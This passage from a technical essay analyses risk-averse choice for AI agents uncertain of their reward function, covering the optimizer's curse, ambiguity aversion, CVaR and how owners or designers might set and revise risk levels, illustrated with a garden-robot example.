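Another argument for caution is the optimizer's curse, the tendency to choose options whose value the agent has overestimated. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated a choice among three equally good options, with estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 1, and found that the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for 30 options.

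The shortfall decreases if one option is clearly better, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation and found an average shortfall of 0.54, instead of the original 0.22, when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart. When they are two standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the agent should move each estimate halfway toward the prior mean. The revised estimates aren't too high on average, even for the chosen option, because they already account for all the evidence used to make the choice. A correct posterior over reward functions therefore needs no further correction.

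The revision can change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the forum essay describes ten boxes of coins, one accurately labeled 50 and nine with very noisy labels. The highest noisy label is 60, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins. Someone with a prior near 45 would choose the box with 50.

The remedy depends on the prior, and in another comment on the forum essay a reader objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use. If the prior's mean is too high, or if it allows for too much variation in the true values, the revised estimates can still be too high. Reward-model ensembles may not include this correction. A tail rule can then help by lowering the scores of policies on which the models disagree, but the agent has probably overestimated the tail average of the policy that scores highest, so the curse is mainly a reason to improve the estimates.

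### Ambiguity aversion

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each contain 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the subject doesn't know the proportions in urn B. When offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, people tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in urn B.

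Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the subject has too little information to settle on one prior, so she considers a set of priors and judges each gamble by its lowest expected utility over the set. To allow this, they weaken independence so that it applies only when the third gamble, H, gives the same result in every state of the world. They also add uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two gambles, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They prove that an agent satisfies these two axioms and the usual remaining ones exactly when it maximizes the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors.

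CVaR has this form, and its ambiguity set is the set of priors. It satisfies the weaker independence axiom because adding a sure amount doesn't change which returns are in the tail.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, replace the minimum with a smooth function. Their agent ranks options by

E_μ[φ(E_π[u])],

where u is utility, π is one possible probability distribution, μ is the agent's belief about which π is right, and φ is an increasing function. A concave φ makes the agent averse to ambiguity, so the model separates how much ambiguity there is from how much the agent dislikes it. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/τ), this is the soft minimum. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, a bet on urn A is worth 50. If the agent thinks that urn B is equally likely to be all red or all black, a bet on urn B is worth 38 at τ = 100. As aversion to ambiguity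 grows without limit, the model approaches that of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such preferences lead to behaviour that most economists would call irrational. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, gives the example of an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can first pay 3 for a promise of 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red for a prize of 10.

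Before the draw, an agent that pays does best by planning to bet on red, because red and yellow together make up 80 balls. Its lowest expected payoff is then 20/3 − 3 = 11/3. An agent that doesn't pay does best by planning to bet on black, for which the lowest expected payoff is 10/3. If both keep to their plans, they bet differently once they know that the ball isn't yellow, although the only remaining difference between them is that one has paid a cost it can't recover. An agent that updates on facts alone avoids this, but may abandon its plan after learning new information, or prefer not to learn it.

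Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's result to a habit that serves people well when someone else can manipulate the odds. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* replies that many of their arguments don't apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best evidence for ambiguity aversion. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

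For the garden robot, the strength of this reply depends on where the probability of 0.1 for function 1 came from. If records of many similar owners support it, the robot's situation is like a bet on urn A, and ambiguity gives no reason for caution. If the designer guessed the prior and β, the situation is closer to a bet on urn B. CVaR with a fixed q is computed the same way in both cases, so ambiguity is a better argument for using several posteriors than for looking at the tail of one.

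### Risk-weighted choice

In *Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak accepts the probabilities and utilities but argues that rational agents may care about "global" properties of an option, such as its worst possible outcome. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak considers maximizing expected utility sufficient for rational preference but not necessary.

Her agent starts with an option's worst utility and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is the agent's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. With r(p) = p², the shortcut's score is

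−40 + 0.9² × 42 + 0.8² × 12 = 1.7,

compared with 6.0 for the verge and 5 for the detour. CVaR has the same form, with r(p) equal to 0 up to p = 1 − q and rising in a straight line to 1 from there.

The main evidence for the theory is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the pattern violates independence in the same way as CVaR did with candidate 3. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1, expected utility requires the utility of $5 million to be below 1.1 for the first preference and above 1.1 for the second. With r(p) = p², any utility between 1.21 and 2.99 is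 consistent with both preferences.

Changing the utilities doesn't always capture caution well. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that a curved utility function can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. For example, the soft minimum at τ = 100 rejects an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 11, but it also rejects an even chance of losing 70 or gaining any amount. CVaR at q = 0.9 rejects the first gamble too, but accepts an even chance of losing 70 or gaining more than 87.5.

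Critics have questioned whether risk-weighted theory handles the Allais choices when each prize is itself a gamble over the rest of a person's life, and whether it exposes agents to sets of bets that guarantee a loss. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) answers both objections. Even if the answers succeed, the theory permits caution but doesn't require it. A robot that acts for an owner would need to know the owner's risk function, and it has no reason to be more cautious than the owner is.

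### When each argument applies

An agent can depart from expected value without choosing a policy that is worse than another under every candidate reward function. The percentile criterion, CVaR, the soft minimum and risk-weighted utility all satisfy monotonicity, so they never rank a policy below another that it matches or beats under every candidate. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that monotonicity and three other axioms single out CVaR, and also gives an axiomatic basis for combining it with the mean. The monotonicity guarantee covers a single choice of policy and can fail if the agent changes its plan after learning.

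The argument for maximizing the mean requires returns that reflect the owner's attitude to gambles, and demonstrations seldom provide evidence of that attitude. In the Boltzmann model, the size of the inferred returns depends partly on how consistently the owner chooses. She might choose the detour every time and still accept a one-in-six risk to the plants, or refuse a much smaller one. The designer can ask her which risks she would accept. If one set of utilities fits her answers, the robot should maximize their mean. If her answers follow the Allais pattern, a risk-weighted rule describes her better.

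When the designer can't improve the posterior any further, the case for caution depends on how much mean return it gives up. For a single owner, taking the verge may be worth the loss of half a point, because it protects against a wrong probability and repeated crossings don't average out the risk. For 10,000 owners whose reward functions are independent draws from the posterior, the shortcut almost certainly gives a higher total return than the verge, although about 1,000 of them lose plants they love. The axioms concern one agent's preferences, so they don't determine whether the other owners' gains make up for that loss.

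## Setting the risk level

A designer who decides that some caution is worthwhile still has to choose a value for the tail fraction q, the blending weight λ, the temperature τ or the radius of an ambiguity set. The posterior alone doesn't determine that value. It describes what the owner may want, but the level of caution depends on how much she would give up to avoid a bad result.

### From the bets the owner would accept

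The most direct procedure is to work out which bets a level would accept and ask the owner whether she agrees. Suppose the robot can keep what it has or take a gamble that loses L with probability p and otherwise gains G. The mean favours the gamble if G is above pL/(1 − p), which is L/99 when p is 1%. If q is larger than p, the tail contains the loss and some of the gains, and CVaR is

[(q − p)G − pL]/q.

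The gain must then exceed pL/(q − p). With a 1% chance of loss and q = 0.1, this threshold is L/9, eleven times the threshold under the mean. If q ≤ p, the tail contains only the loss, so no gain is large enough.

This shows how strict some common settings are. At q = 0.05, the robot would turn down any gain, however large, that came with a 5% chance of losing a single point. An owner who finds this too cautious needs a larger q or some weight on the mean. With λ = 0.5 and the same q, the robot would accept the gamble for a gain of about 1.1 times the loss. The percentile criterion can be too lenient. At q = 0.1, the robot would accept a 1% chance of any loss, however large, in return for any gain.

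The soft minimum accepts the gamble if

p · exp(L/τ) + (1 − p) · exp(−G/τ) < 1.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the gain grows, but the first term stays the same. A robot using the soft minimum therefore refuses a loss of τ ln(1/p) or more, however large the gain. For p = 1%, ln(1/p) is about 4.6, so the designer can ask the owner for the largest loss they would risk at a 1% chance for any gain, and divide it by 4.6 to get the temperature. If the owner answers 46 in the garden's units, τ is 10 and the robot takes the verge.

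| Loss, with a 1% chance | Gain needed: mean | Gain needed: CVaR, q = 0.1 | Gain needed: soft minimum, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 5.6 | No gain is enough |

A second question can test whether the owner's attitude fits the criterion. Under CVaR, doubling the loss should double the gain she demands. Under the soft minimum, the largest loss she would risk at a 10% probability should be half the largest she would risk at 1%, because ln 10 is half of ln 100. If her answers fit neither pattern, no value of q or τ will reproduce them.

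One answer also can't determine both q and λ. An owner who demands a gain of L/9 to accept a 1% chance of losing L could have q = 0.1 and λ = 0, or q = 0.05 and λ = 0.53. If the chance of loss were 10%, the owner would refuse the gamble at any gain under the first setting, but would accept it for a gain of 1.1L under the second.

The questions should describe the kinds of losses the agent could cause. Brown and colleagues compare a car that detects an unknown object in the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum has much less need for caution. They also warn against pure caution even when the stakes are high, because a car that optimizes only for unlikely events might never merge onto a busy highway.

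This procedure needs returns in a unit that the owner understands, such as minutes or money. It fails if she can't give stable answers about rare losses, which most people seldom have to put a value on. It also counts her caution twice if the returns are already utilities.

Some owners may find it easier to name a return they would be content with. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, call this the satisficing approach, in which the decision maker sets a target and takes the most robust decision that still reaches it in the worst case. In the garden, the robot would look for the smallest q at which some route's tail average meets the target. For a target of 5.5, the smallest q is 0.44, and the route is the verge. For a target of 7, it is 0.94, and only the shortcut qualifies. The result can be very sensitive to the target. For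 example, the detour meets a target of exactly 5 at every q, but with a target slightly above 5 the smallest workable q jumps to about 0.37.

### From the frontier of mean and tail

If the owner can't say in advance how much she would give up, the designer can show her the available trade-offs. The agent finds the best policy for each of a range of settings and records its mean and CVaR. At q = 0.2, the three garden routes give the following results.

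| Route | Mean | CVaR, q = 0.2 | Range of λ in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 5 | 5 | Below 0.57 |
| Verge | 6.9 | 2.5 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| Shortcut | 7.4 | −19 | Above 0.98 |

Moving from the shortcut to the verge lowers the mean return by 0.5 points and raises the tail average by 21.5, a gain of 43 points for each point given up. Moving from the verge to the detour lowers the mean by another 1.9 and raises the tail average by 2.5, a gain of only 1.3 per point. The verge is therefore the natural compromise unless the owner cares about the tail nearly as much as about the mean, or more. The designer can explain λ to the owner through the ratio λ/(1 − λ), which is the number of points of tail average that the robot requires for each point of mean return it gives up. This ratio is 1.3 at the switch between the detour and the verge, and 43 at the switch between the verge and the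 shortcut.

Gotoh and colleagues prove that, for a whole class of problems, a little caution lowers the variance of the reward with little loss in its mean. Their decision maker has a finite data set and guards against an adversary who can depart from it, at a penalty of 1/δ per unit of divergence. With KL divergence, this is the soft minimum at τ = 1/δ. For a small δ, robustness lowers the variance of the reward on new data roughly in proportion to δ, while the main reduction in the mean is proportional only to δ². At the decision with the highest mean, a small change in any direction barely affects the mean but can still greatly affect the variance.

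The same pattern appeared in real data. In a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of returns, δ = 3 cut the estimated variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. In a logistic regression on breast cancer data, δ = 0.2 cut the variance by 33% and improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1%. At δ = 0.4 the log-likelihood was about the same as with no robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

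The proof assumes that the reward is strictly concave in the decision, but when an agent chooses visit counts, its returns are linear in those counts. The policy with the highest mean is therefore usually at a corner of the set of possible policies, where moving away lowers the mean in direct proportion to the distance moved. A small amount of caution may then leave the policy unchanged, as with the garden robot at any λ above 0.98, and the first change may lower the mean return by a little or a lot. The designer has to calculate the frontier to find out.

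A frontier calculated from one sample also makes the policies that the agent chose on that sample look better than they are. Gotoh and colleagues correct for this with the bootstrap. They draw a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, find the best decision on it for each δ, and score that decision on the original data. After many repetitions, they average the means and variances and add the variation between repetitions to the variance. The method only needs to get the frontier's shape right, not its size, because the shape shows where extra caution stops being worthwhile. For the portfolio, they suggest a δ between 2 and 5. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the bootstrap approximated the shape better with 50 observations than with 10.

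An agent that learns from demonstrations could resample them, infer a new posterior from each resample, and score the resulting policies under the original posterior. This requires more than a handful of demonstrations, and it doesn't correct errors in the prior or the assumed reliability β, because every resample uses the same model. A frontier shows only how much expected reward the agent gives up for more caution. If every increase in caution gives up a lot, or every increase gives up little, the owner still has to decide how much expected reward she is willing to lose.

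### From held-out human judgements

A designer can also train a policy at each of several settings, ask people to judge the behaviour in new situations, and keep the setting they rate highest. This is a poor way to choose a level for a single owner, because she has only one true reward function. If she doesn't mind about the plants, she will rate the shortcut highest and the designer will choose λ = 1. If she minds a lot, she will prefer the detour and the designer will choose a low λ. Her ratings are evidence about which reward function is right, so the robot should use them to update its posterior.

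Held-out judgements are more useful for setting the risk level when they come from many owners or many tasks, each with its own posterior and true reward function. The designer can then see how often caution prevented a bad result and how much reward it gave up the rest of the time. To have 20 cases in the worst tenth, she would need about 200 owners.

How the designer measures performance matters as much as the number of cases. Gotoh and colleagues point out that the usual machine learning practice of choosing the setting with the best average on new data ignores the main benefit of robustness. In their portfolio example it selects δ = 0, which means no robustness. In the logistic regression it selects δ = 0.2, although larger values would have reduced the variance further with almost no loss in average performance. An average over a small validation set can also miss the rare disasters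 that caution is meant to prevent. The designer should therefore compare the settings on their worst results as well as their averages, and include situations chosen because they could go badly.

Ruan and colleagues used cross-validation to choose parameters when comparing their return-risk model with BROIL. For BROIL, they tried five values of λ from 0 to 1 and tail fractions of 5%, 10% and 15%. For their own model, they chose which tail fractions to try based on the percentile of return used to score policies in the final test. When that was the 15th percentile, they tried 3%, 6%, 9%, 12% and 15%. They could use cross-validation because their decision maker saw at least 100 samples of the rewards and could hold some back. An agent that never observes the true reward has no such samples. It could hold back draws from its own posterior instead, but this would test only whether it had drawn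 enough of them.

Picking the setting with the best estimated performance tends to overstate how good it is, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. Suppose 25 settings are equally good and the designer estimates the win rate of each from 400 separate judgements. Each estimate has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 25 will be about 5 points too high on average. Judging all the policies on the same prompts makes the errors similar and reduces the bias, but doesn't remove it. Choosing the setting on one set of judgements and reporting its performance on another avoids the bias. Comparisons between methods need the same precaution, which PG-BROIL's TrashBot and Boxing results lacked.

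### From sample sizes and confidence levels

The number of samples limits how low q can be set. To have at least 100 of N samples in the tail, a designer has to keep q at or above 100/N. If returns are roughly normal and N is 2,000, the standard error, as a percentage of the standard deviation of returns, is about 2% for the mean, 6% for CVaR at q = 0.05 and 10% for CVaR at q = 0.01. If two policies differ by less than the standard error at a more cautious setting, the choice between them at that setting is largely due to chance.

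*Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* is one attempt to get around this limit.

That 2019 paper lists 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 as typical values of alpha, which correspond to q = 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. At q = 0.001, the tail contains two of 2,000 samples. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the more extreme samples and extends it beyond them. The paper considers only continuous distributions, and the method suits tails that thin out smoothly. The garden posterior puts a tenth of its probability at −40 and none nearby, so a curve fitted to samples that missed function 1 would not reveal the disaster.

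The usual statistical procedure is to choose the radius of an ambiguity set so that the set contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues call this "open loop" because it ignores how the decision performs. In their portfolio example, these levels gave solutions at the conservative end of the frontier. A set that covers the whole distribution guards against errors in every direction, including many that hardly affect the decision.

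For an agent with a posterior, the same procedure can also give far too little protection. A confidence set built from posterior samples covers only the error from drawing a finite number of them. With ten equally likely reward functions and 2,000 independent draws, a standard large-sample approximation gives a KL radius of about 0.004 for 95% confidence. But after the robot has watched the owner take the detour once, the posterior for β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.99 from the posterior for β = 0.1. A radius that covered a mistake about β would need to be more than 200 times as large, and more draws would increase that ratio. The designer can set the radius from such differences between plausible models, but the stated confidence then depends on her judgement of which models are plausible.

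### From a fixed rule

A designer can avoid choosing the level directly by tying it to some other quantity. Hahami and colleagues do this for language models by setting the variance weight to 1/(2β), where β is now the KL coefficient. Translating the level into a bet shows how strict the underlying soft minimum can be. At β = 0.01, its temperature is also 0.01, so it would reject a response with a 1% chance of scoring 0.046 points below a safe alternative, however good the response would otherwise be. If scores typically differ by about a point between responses, few developers would choose that level deliberately.

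The two coefficients can differ because they serve different purposes. The KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves from its starting model, which may be useful even with a perfect reward model, for example to keep the text fluent. The temperature reflects how much the developer fears errors in the reward. Hahami and colleagues therefore allow a temperature of cβ, where c reflects the desired pessimism relative to the KL penalty, so the variance weight becomes 1/(2cβ). To reproduce the weight of 0.1 that Coste and colleagues used with a KL coefficient of 0.01, c would have to be 500. An advantage of c is that it doesn't depend on the units of reward, but the developer still has to choose it by one of the other procedures.

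Bank regulation sets a fixed level instead. The Basel Framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements, requires banks that use their own models for market risk to calculate expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at the 97.5th percentile, or q = 0.025. They must do this daily for the whole bank and for each trading desk. The version that reflects the shift to expected shortfall has an effective date of 1 January 2023. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at this level is 2.34 standard deviations from the mean, almost the same as the 2.33 for value at risk at 99%.

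A convention makes results comparable and stops designers from adjusting the level until they get the policy they wanted. But the reasons behind the banking convention don't carry over to an uncertain reward function. A bank uses CVaR to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses, and it can check its model against a new result every trading day. The garden robot uses CVaR to choose a route and may never learn the true reward. At q = 0.025, the robot would also be following the worst-case rule.

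### Who chooses, and how to test the choice

The person who bears the losses should have the main say in setting the risk level. The designer should supply the probabilities and explain what each setting would do. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) takes a similar view of models that must work in unfamiliar conditions, and treats the CVaR level as a way for operators to express their own risk aversion. If an agent can run at many tail fractions, as the language model of Liu and colleagues can, the operator can choose the level after training.

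The owner shouldn't decide alone when others share the risk. A passenger in a hurry might accept a risk level that pedestrians would reject. The Basel rules suggest one way to handle such cases. They set a minimum standard, and individual banks or their supervisors may apply a stricter one. Whoever chooses should also understand the limits of the risk level. Brown and colleagues warn that people can make or interpret these trade-offs incorrectly, that financial systems still fail despite their risk measures, and that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

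Before deploying the agent, the designer should check whether a slightly different risk level would change the agent's behaviour. The designer should also set a date to review the level, since *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) points out that changes in the environment may alter an agent's risk tolerance. In the garden, the ranges of λ for three tail fractions are as follows.

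| Tail fraction q | Detour | Verge | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| 0.5 | Never | Below 0.91 | Above 0.91 |

Any λ between 0.68 and 0.91 selects the verge at all three tail fractions, so an owner and a designer who disagree within those limits don't need to resolve their disagreement.

The designer should test the probabilities in the same way. At q = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, the verge scores 6.0 on the blended objective, the detour 5 and the shortcut 2.1. If the probability of function 1 doubles to 0.2, at the expense of functions 3 to 10, the verge still scores highest, with 5.2 against 5 for the detour. If it halves to 0.05, the shortcut scores highest, with 7.0 against 6.6 for the verge. The robot's route is therefore more sensitive to a factor-of-two change in one probability than to changes in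 λ across most of its plausible range, so the designer would do better to ask the owner about her plants than to refine the risk level.

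## Changing the risk level as evidence and stakes change

An agent with a fixed risk level can become more or less cautious after deployment, because new evidence changes the posterior and therefore the policy that the level selects. The designer may also want the level itself to depend on the situation.

### How caution fades at a fixed level

If a policy's return is roughly normal under the posterior, its CVaR at q = 0.1 is the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations. The multiplier of 1.75 depends only on q. The standard deviation falls as the agent learns, so the deduction for uncertainty falls too.

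Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and applies CVaR to its posterior at every step. For a given policy, the value the agent calculates is on average lower than the true value. Each state that the policy visits contributes a shortfall proportional to

σ · φ(z) / (q√N),

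where N is the number of observed transitions and φ(z) is the standard normal density at the edge of the tail. σ is larger where the value of the next state varies more and where observations are scarcer. The factor φ(z)/q is the multiplier from the normal case, 1.75 at q = 0.1. Four times as much data halves the shortfall at any q, so the designer doesn't have to raise q for the agent to become bolder.

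The theorem assumes that a steady share of the data comes from the policy's own actions and that the model is correct. If the posterior narrows around the wrong reward function, the policy becomes less cautious just as quickly as it would with the right one.

### Why it may not fade

A cautious agent tends to avoid the options it knows least about, so it gets no data on them. Suppose a familiar route returns 5 for certain, while an unfamiliar one has a posterior mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. At q = 0.1 the unfamiliar route's CVaR is 3.5, so the agent takes the familiar one. It learns nothing about the unfamiliar route by doing so, and it makes the same choice next time.

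Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, simulated a milder case where the familiar option stops giving rewards after a few trials. An agent that maximized the mean switched to the alternative on trial 10. Agents with q = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13, because they were more uncertain about the option they hadn't been using.

Wang and Zhou make their agent explore by estimating CVaR from few posterior samples. At q = 0.1, the agent draws ten values for each option and judges the option by the lowest. In the example above, all ten draws for the unfamiliar route exceed 5 about 18% of the time, so the robot would soon try it. At q = 0.01, the agent draws 100 values, and the chance that all of them exceed 5 drops to about one in 30 million.

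Wang and Zhou tested this on a repeated choice among ten options, where the agent saw a noisy reward after each choice. Agents with q = 0.5 and q = 0.2 lost less reward than Thompson sampling, a standard method that uses a single draw. The agent with q = 0.1 had the smallest cumulative loss after about 50,000 rounds and the largest after 200,000. This suggests starting with a low q and raising it, although they tested only fixed levels. This approach also relies on the agent seeing its rewards, which the garden robot can't do.

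### Asking the designer

Suppose the robot instead asks the owner whether she prefers the shortcut or the detour, and she answers without error. She chooses the detour under functions 1 and 2 and the shortcut under the other eight. After either answer, one route is best under every remaining function, so maximizing the mean, CVaR or the worst case selects the same route. The robot's return is then 5 under functions 1 and 2 and 14 under the rest, an average of 12.2. If it takes the shortcut without asking, the average is 7.4.

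However, a strict tail criterion gives the robot no reason to ask. At q = 0.2, asking first has a CVaR of 5, the same as taking the detour straight away, so the robot would not ask if the question took even 0.1 points' worth of the owner's time. At q = 0.5, asking first has a CVaR of 10.4 and the best route without asking, the verge, has 5.8, so the question would be worth 4.6 points. A designer who wants a very cautious agent to ask questions therefore needs a separate rule for when to ask. A help action like the one in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' experiments isn't enough, because it earned a fixed reward but gave the agent no information.

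Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, choose questions by how much the agent expects to learn. Each query is a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent updates its posterior with the likelihood from inverse reward design, which is cheaper to compute here because the normalizer covers only the functions in the query. It selects the query with the largest

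H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average runs over the posterior for r. The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the agent knew the reward function, so the agent doesn't favour questions that people answer erratically. For the garden question the difference is 0.72 bits.

A small query can reveal more than a free choice among all reward functions, because it can make the designer compare two suboptimal behaviours. In one example, a woman designing a flight-booking agent forgets to penalize overnight flights, but the agent still books the right flight in training. She then gets a query with two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the $8 flight, the agent gets evidence that she wants to avoid overnight flights,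 which her original reward function left out.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight booking and a small navigation task, measuring performance in 100 new environments. Small queries chosen at random beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, although the agent initially learned more from larger ones. Choosing informative queries instead of random ones improved results considerably. The designer could also set one or a few feature weights while the agent fixed the others, and this worked even when the true reward included interactions between features. But when the agent wrongly assumed there were no interactions, its posterior narrowed and its performance in new environments stayed poor. A risk criterion would have had little effect in that case, because the posterior had little spread left.

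The simulated designers made errors at exactly the rate the agent assumed, but real designers wouldn't. The agent also planned with the mean reward function, and it couldn't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* addresses these last two problems. The agent groups the environments it encounters during deployment into batches, asks the designer to answer each query separately for every environment in the batch, and carries the posterior over to the next batch. It plans cautiously until the posterior settles. In simulated grid worlds, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward function. The batch method identified it after 30 answers with five environments per batch and after 10 answers with ten environments per batch.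 It needed about 40 answers when each new batch introduced unfamiliar features.

While the posterior was wide, the cautious planner earned much less true reward than one that maximized the mean. The gap closed abruptly at about the time the mean planner's performance became optimal, so the cautious planner became less cautious without any change in its risk setting. The benefit of caution is harder to judge because the reported results don't show whether it prevented any serious losses under the true reward. With unfamiliar features, the cautious planner's returns had nearly half the variance of the mean planner's, but this was variance under the agent's own posterior, and the planner was designed to reduce that variance.

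### Levels that depend on the situation

An operator who wants to change the risk level between uses can train one policy that takes the level as an input. Liu and colleagues did this for language models by adding a small set of parameters whose effect depends on the level. They trained at tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at values in between. On a safety task with a 70-million-parameter model, the worst fifth of the adjustable model's responses scored 8.54 on average. A model trained for that level scored 8.58, and one trained at 0.9 scored 5.57. An untrained model with the level stated in its prompt scored 0.98.

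In the same experiments, relaxing the level gained almost nothing on the safety task. The model trained at 0.1 scored 9.14 when judged at 0.8, against 9.21 for a model trained at 0.8. For movie reviews the corresponding scores were 0.79 and 0.91, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.25 between training runs. All these levels concern the tail of a model's responses under one reward model, so the method remains untested for uncertainty about the reward function. Liu and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing the level, but they recommend that operators restrict it to a tested range and log changes, because a user could raise it to weaken a safeguard.

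The risk level could also depend on how hard a mistake is to undo. In Wang and Zhou's other experiment, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes, without knowing how likely it is to get out of a hole on each attempt. They ran the experiment 500 times at each of the tail fractions 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Chance of escape per attempt | Average attempts to escape | Best tail fraction of the four |
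|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 |

When holes were easy to escape, falling in did little harm and taught the agent that they were safe. More caution was worthwhile when escape was hard, though q = 0.01 was only slightly better than q = 0.1 and took about seven times as much computation. Each agent kept the same q throughout, and Wang and Zhou identified the best value afterwards. The results support a lower q when mistakes are hard to reverse, but the experiments didn't test an agent that judges reversibility for itself.

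Lowering q in unfamiliar situations is less promising. If the candidate reward functions disagree about a new situation, CVaR already lowers the score of policies that enter it, so also lowering q counts the same uncertainty twice. If they agree only because they share an error, lowering q changes nothing. An agent that detects something unfamiliar should widen its posterior or ask a person. The batch method starts with a wide range of weights for a new feature and then queries the designer, so it does both.

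### When a cautious agent would pay not to learn

The earlier example with six reward functions showed that new evidence can make an agent that uses CVaR reverse its decision. The possibility of a reversal can also give the agent a reason to avoid the evidence. Suppose there are four equally likely reward functions and q = 0.5. Before acting, the agent will learn from a signal whether the true function is among the first two or the last two.

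| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Functions 3 and 4 | CVaR before the signal | CVaR if 1 and 2 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 10 | 20 each | 5 | 0 |
| Option B | 4 | 4 | 20 each | 4 | 4 |

Before the signal arrives, the tail contains functions 1 and 2, and A has the higher average. The signal might be the owner's answer to a question. If it rules out functions 3 and 4, the tail contains only the worse of the two that remain, so the agent switches to B. An agent that foresees the switch knows that its plan will be worth 4 if it receives the signal and 5 if it acts without it, so it would give up as much as 1 point to avoid the signal.

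An agent that maximizes the mean chooses A in both cases and never loses by receiving free information. The soft minimum at a fixed temperature has the same advantage. The problem with CVaR extends beyond this example. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) calls a policy time-consistent if it remains optimal at every later stage, and concludes that decision problems using most coherent risk measures lack this property. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) notes that financial firms nevertheless usually reapply one fixed measure at each date.

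The agent can commit to A at the start and carry it out whatever the signal shows. Its plan is then worth 5, and it has no reason to avoid the information. But after bad news it has to take an option it would reject if it applied its risk level again to the updated probabilities. An owner who can see that only functions 1 and 2 remain may not want it to go ahead with A.

The agent can instead use a **nested risk measure**, which calculates CVaR after each possible signal and then takes the CVaR of those results. After the signal, A is worth 0 or 20 and B is worth 4 or 20, so the agent plans to choose B and does so. The agent no longer changes its mind, but it still prefers to avoid information, because without the signal there is only one stage and A is still worth 5.

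Nesting also makes the agent more cautious as stages are added. At q = 0.1, two stages can make it focus on the worst 1% of cases, and three on the worst 0.1%. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that an optimal policy under nested CVaR can still be inconsistent, because improvements outside the tail don't change CVaR. In the example above, a plan that threw away 5 points under functions 3 and 4 would score the same beforehand as one that didn't. Adding a little weight on the mean breaks such ties.

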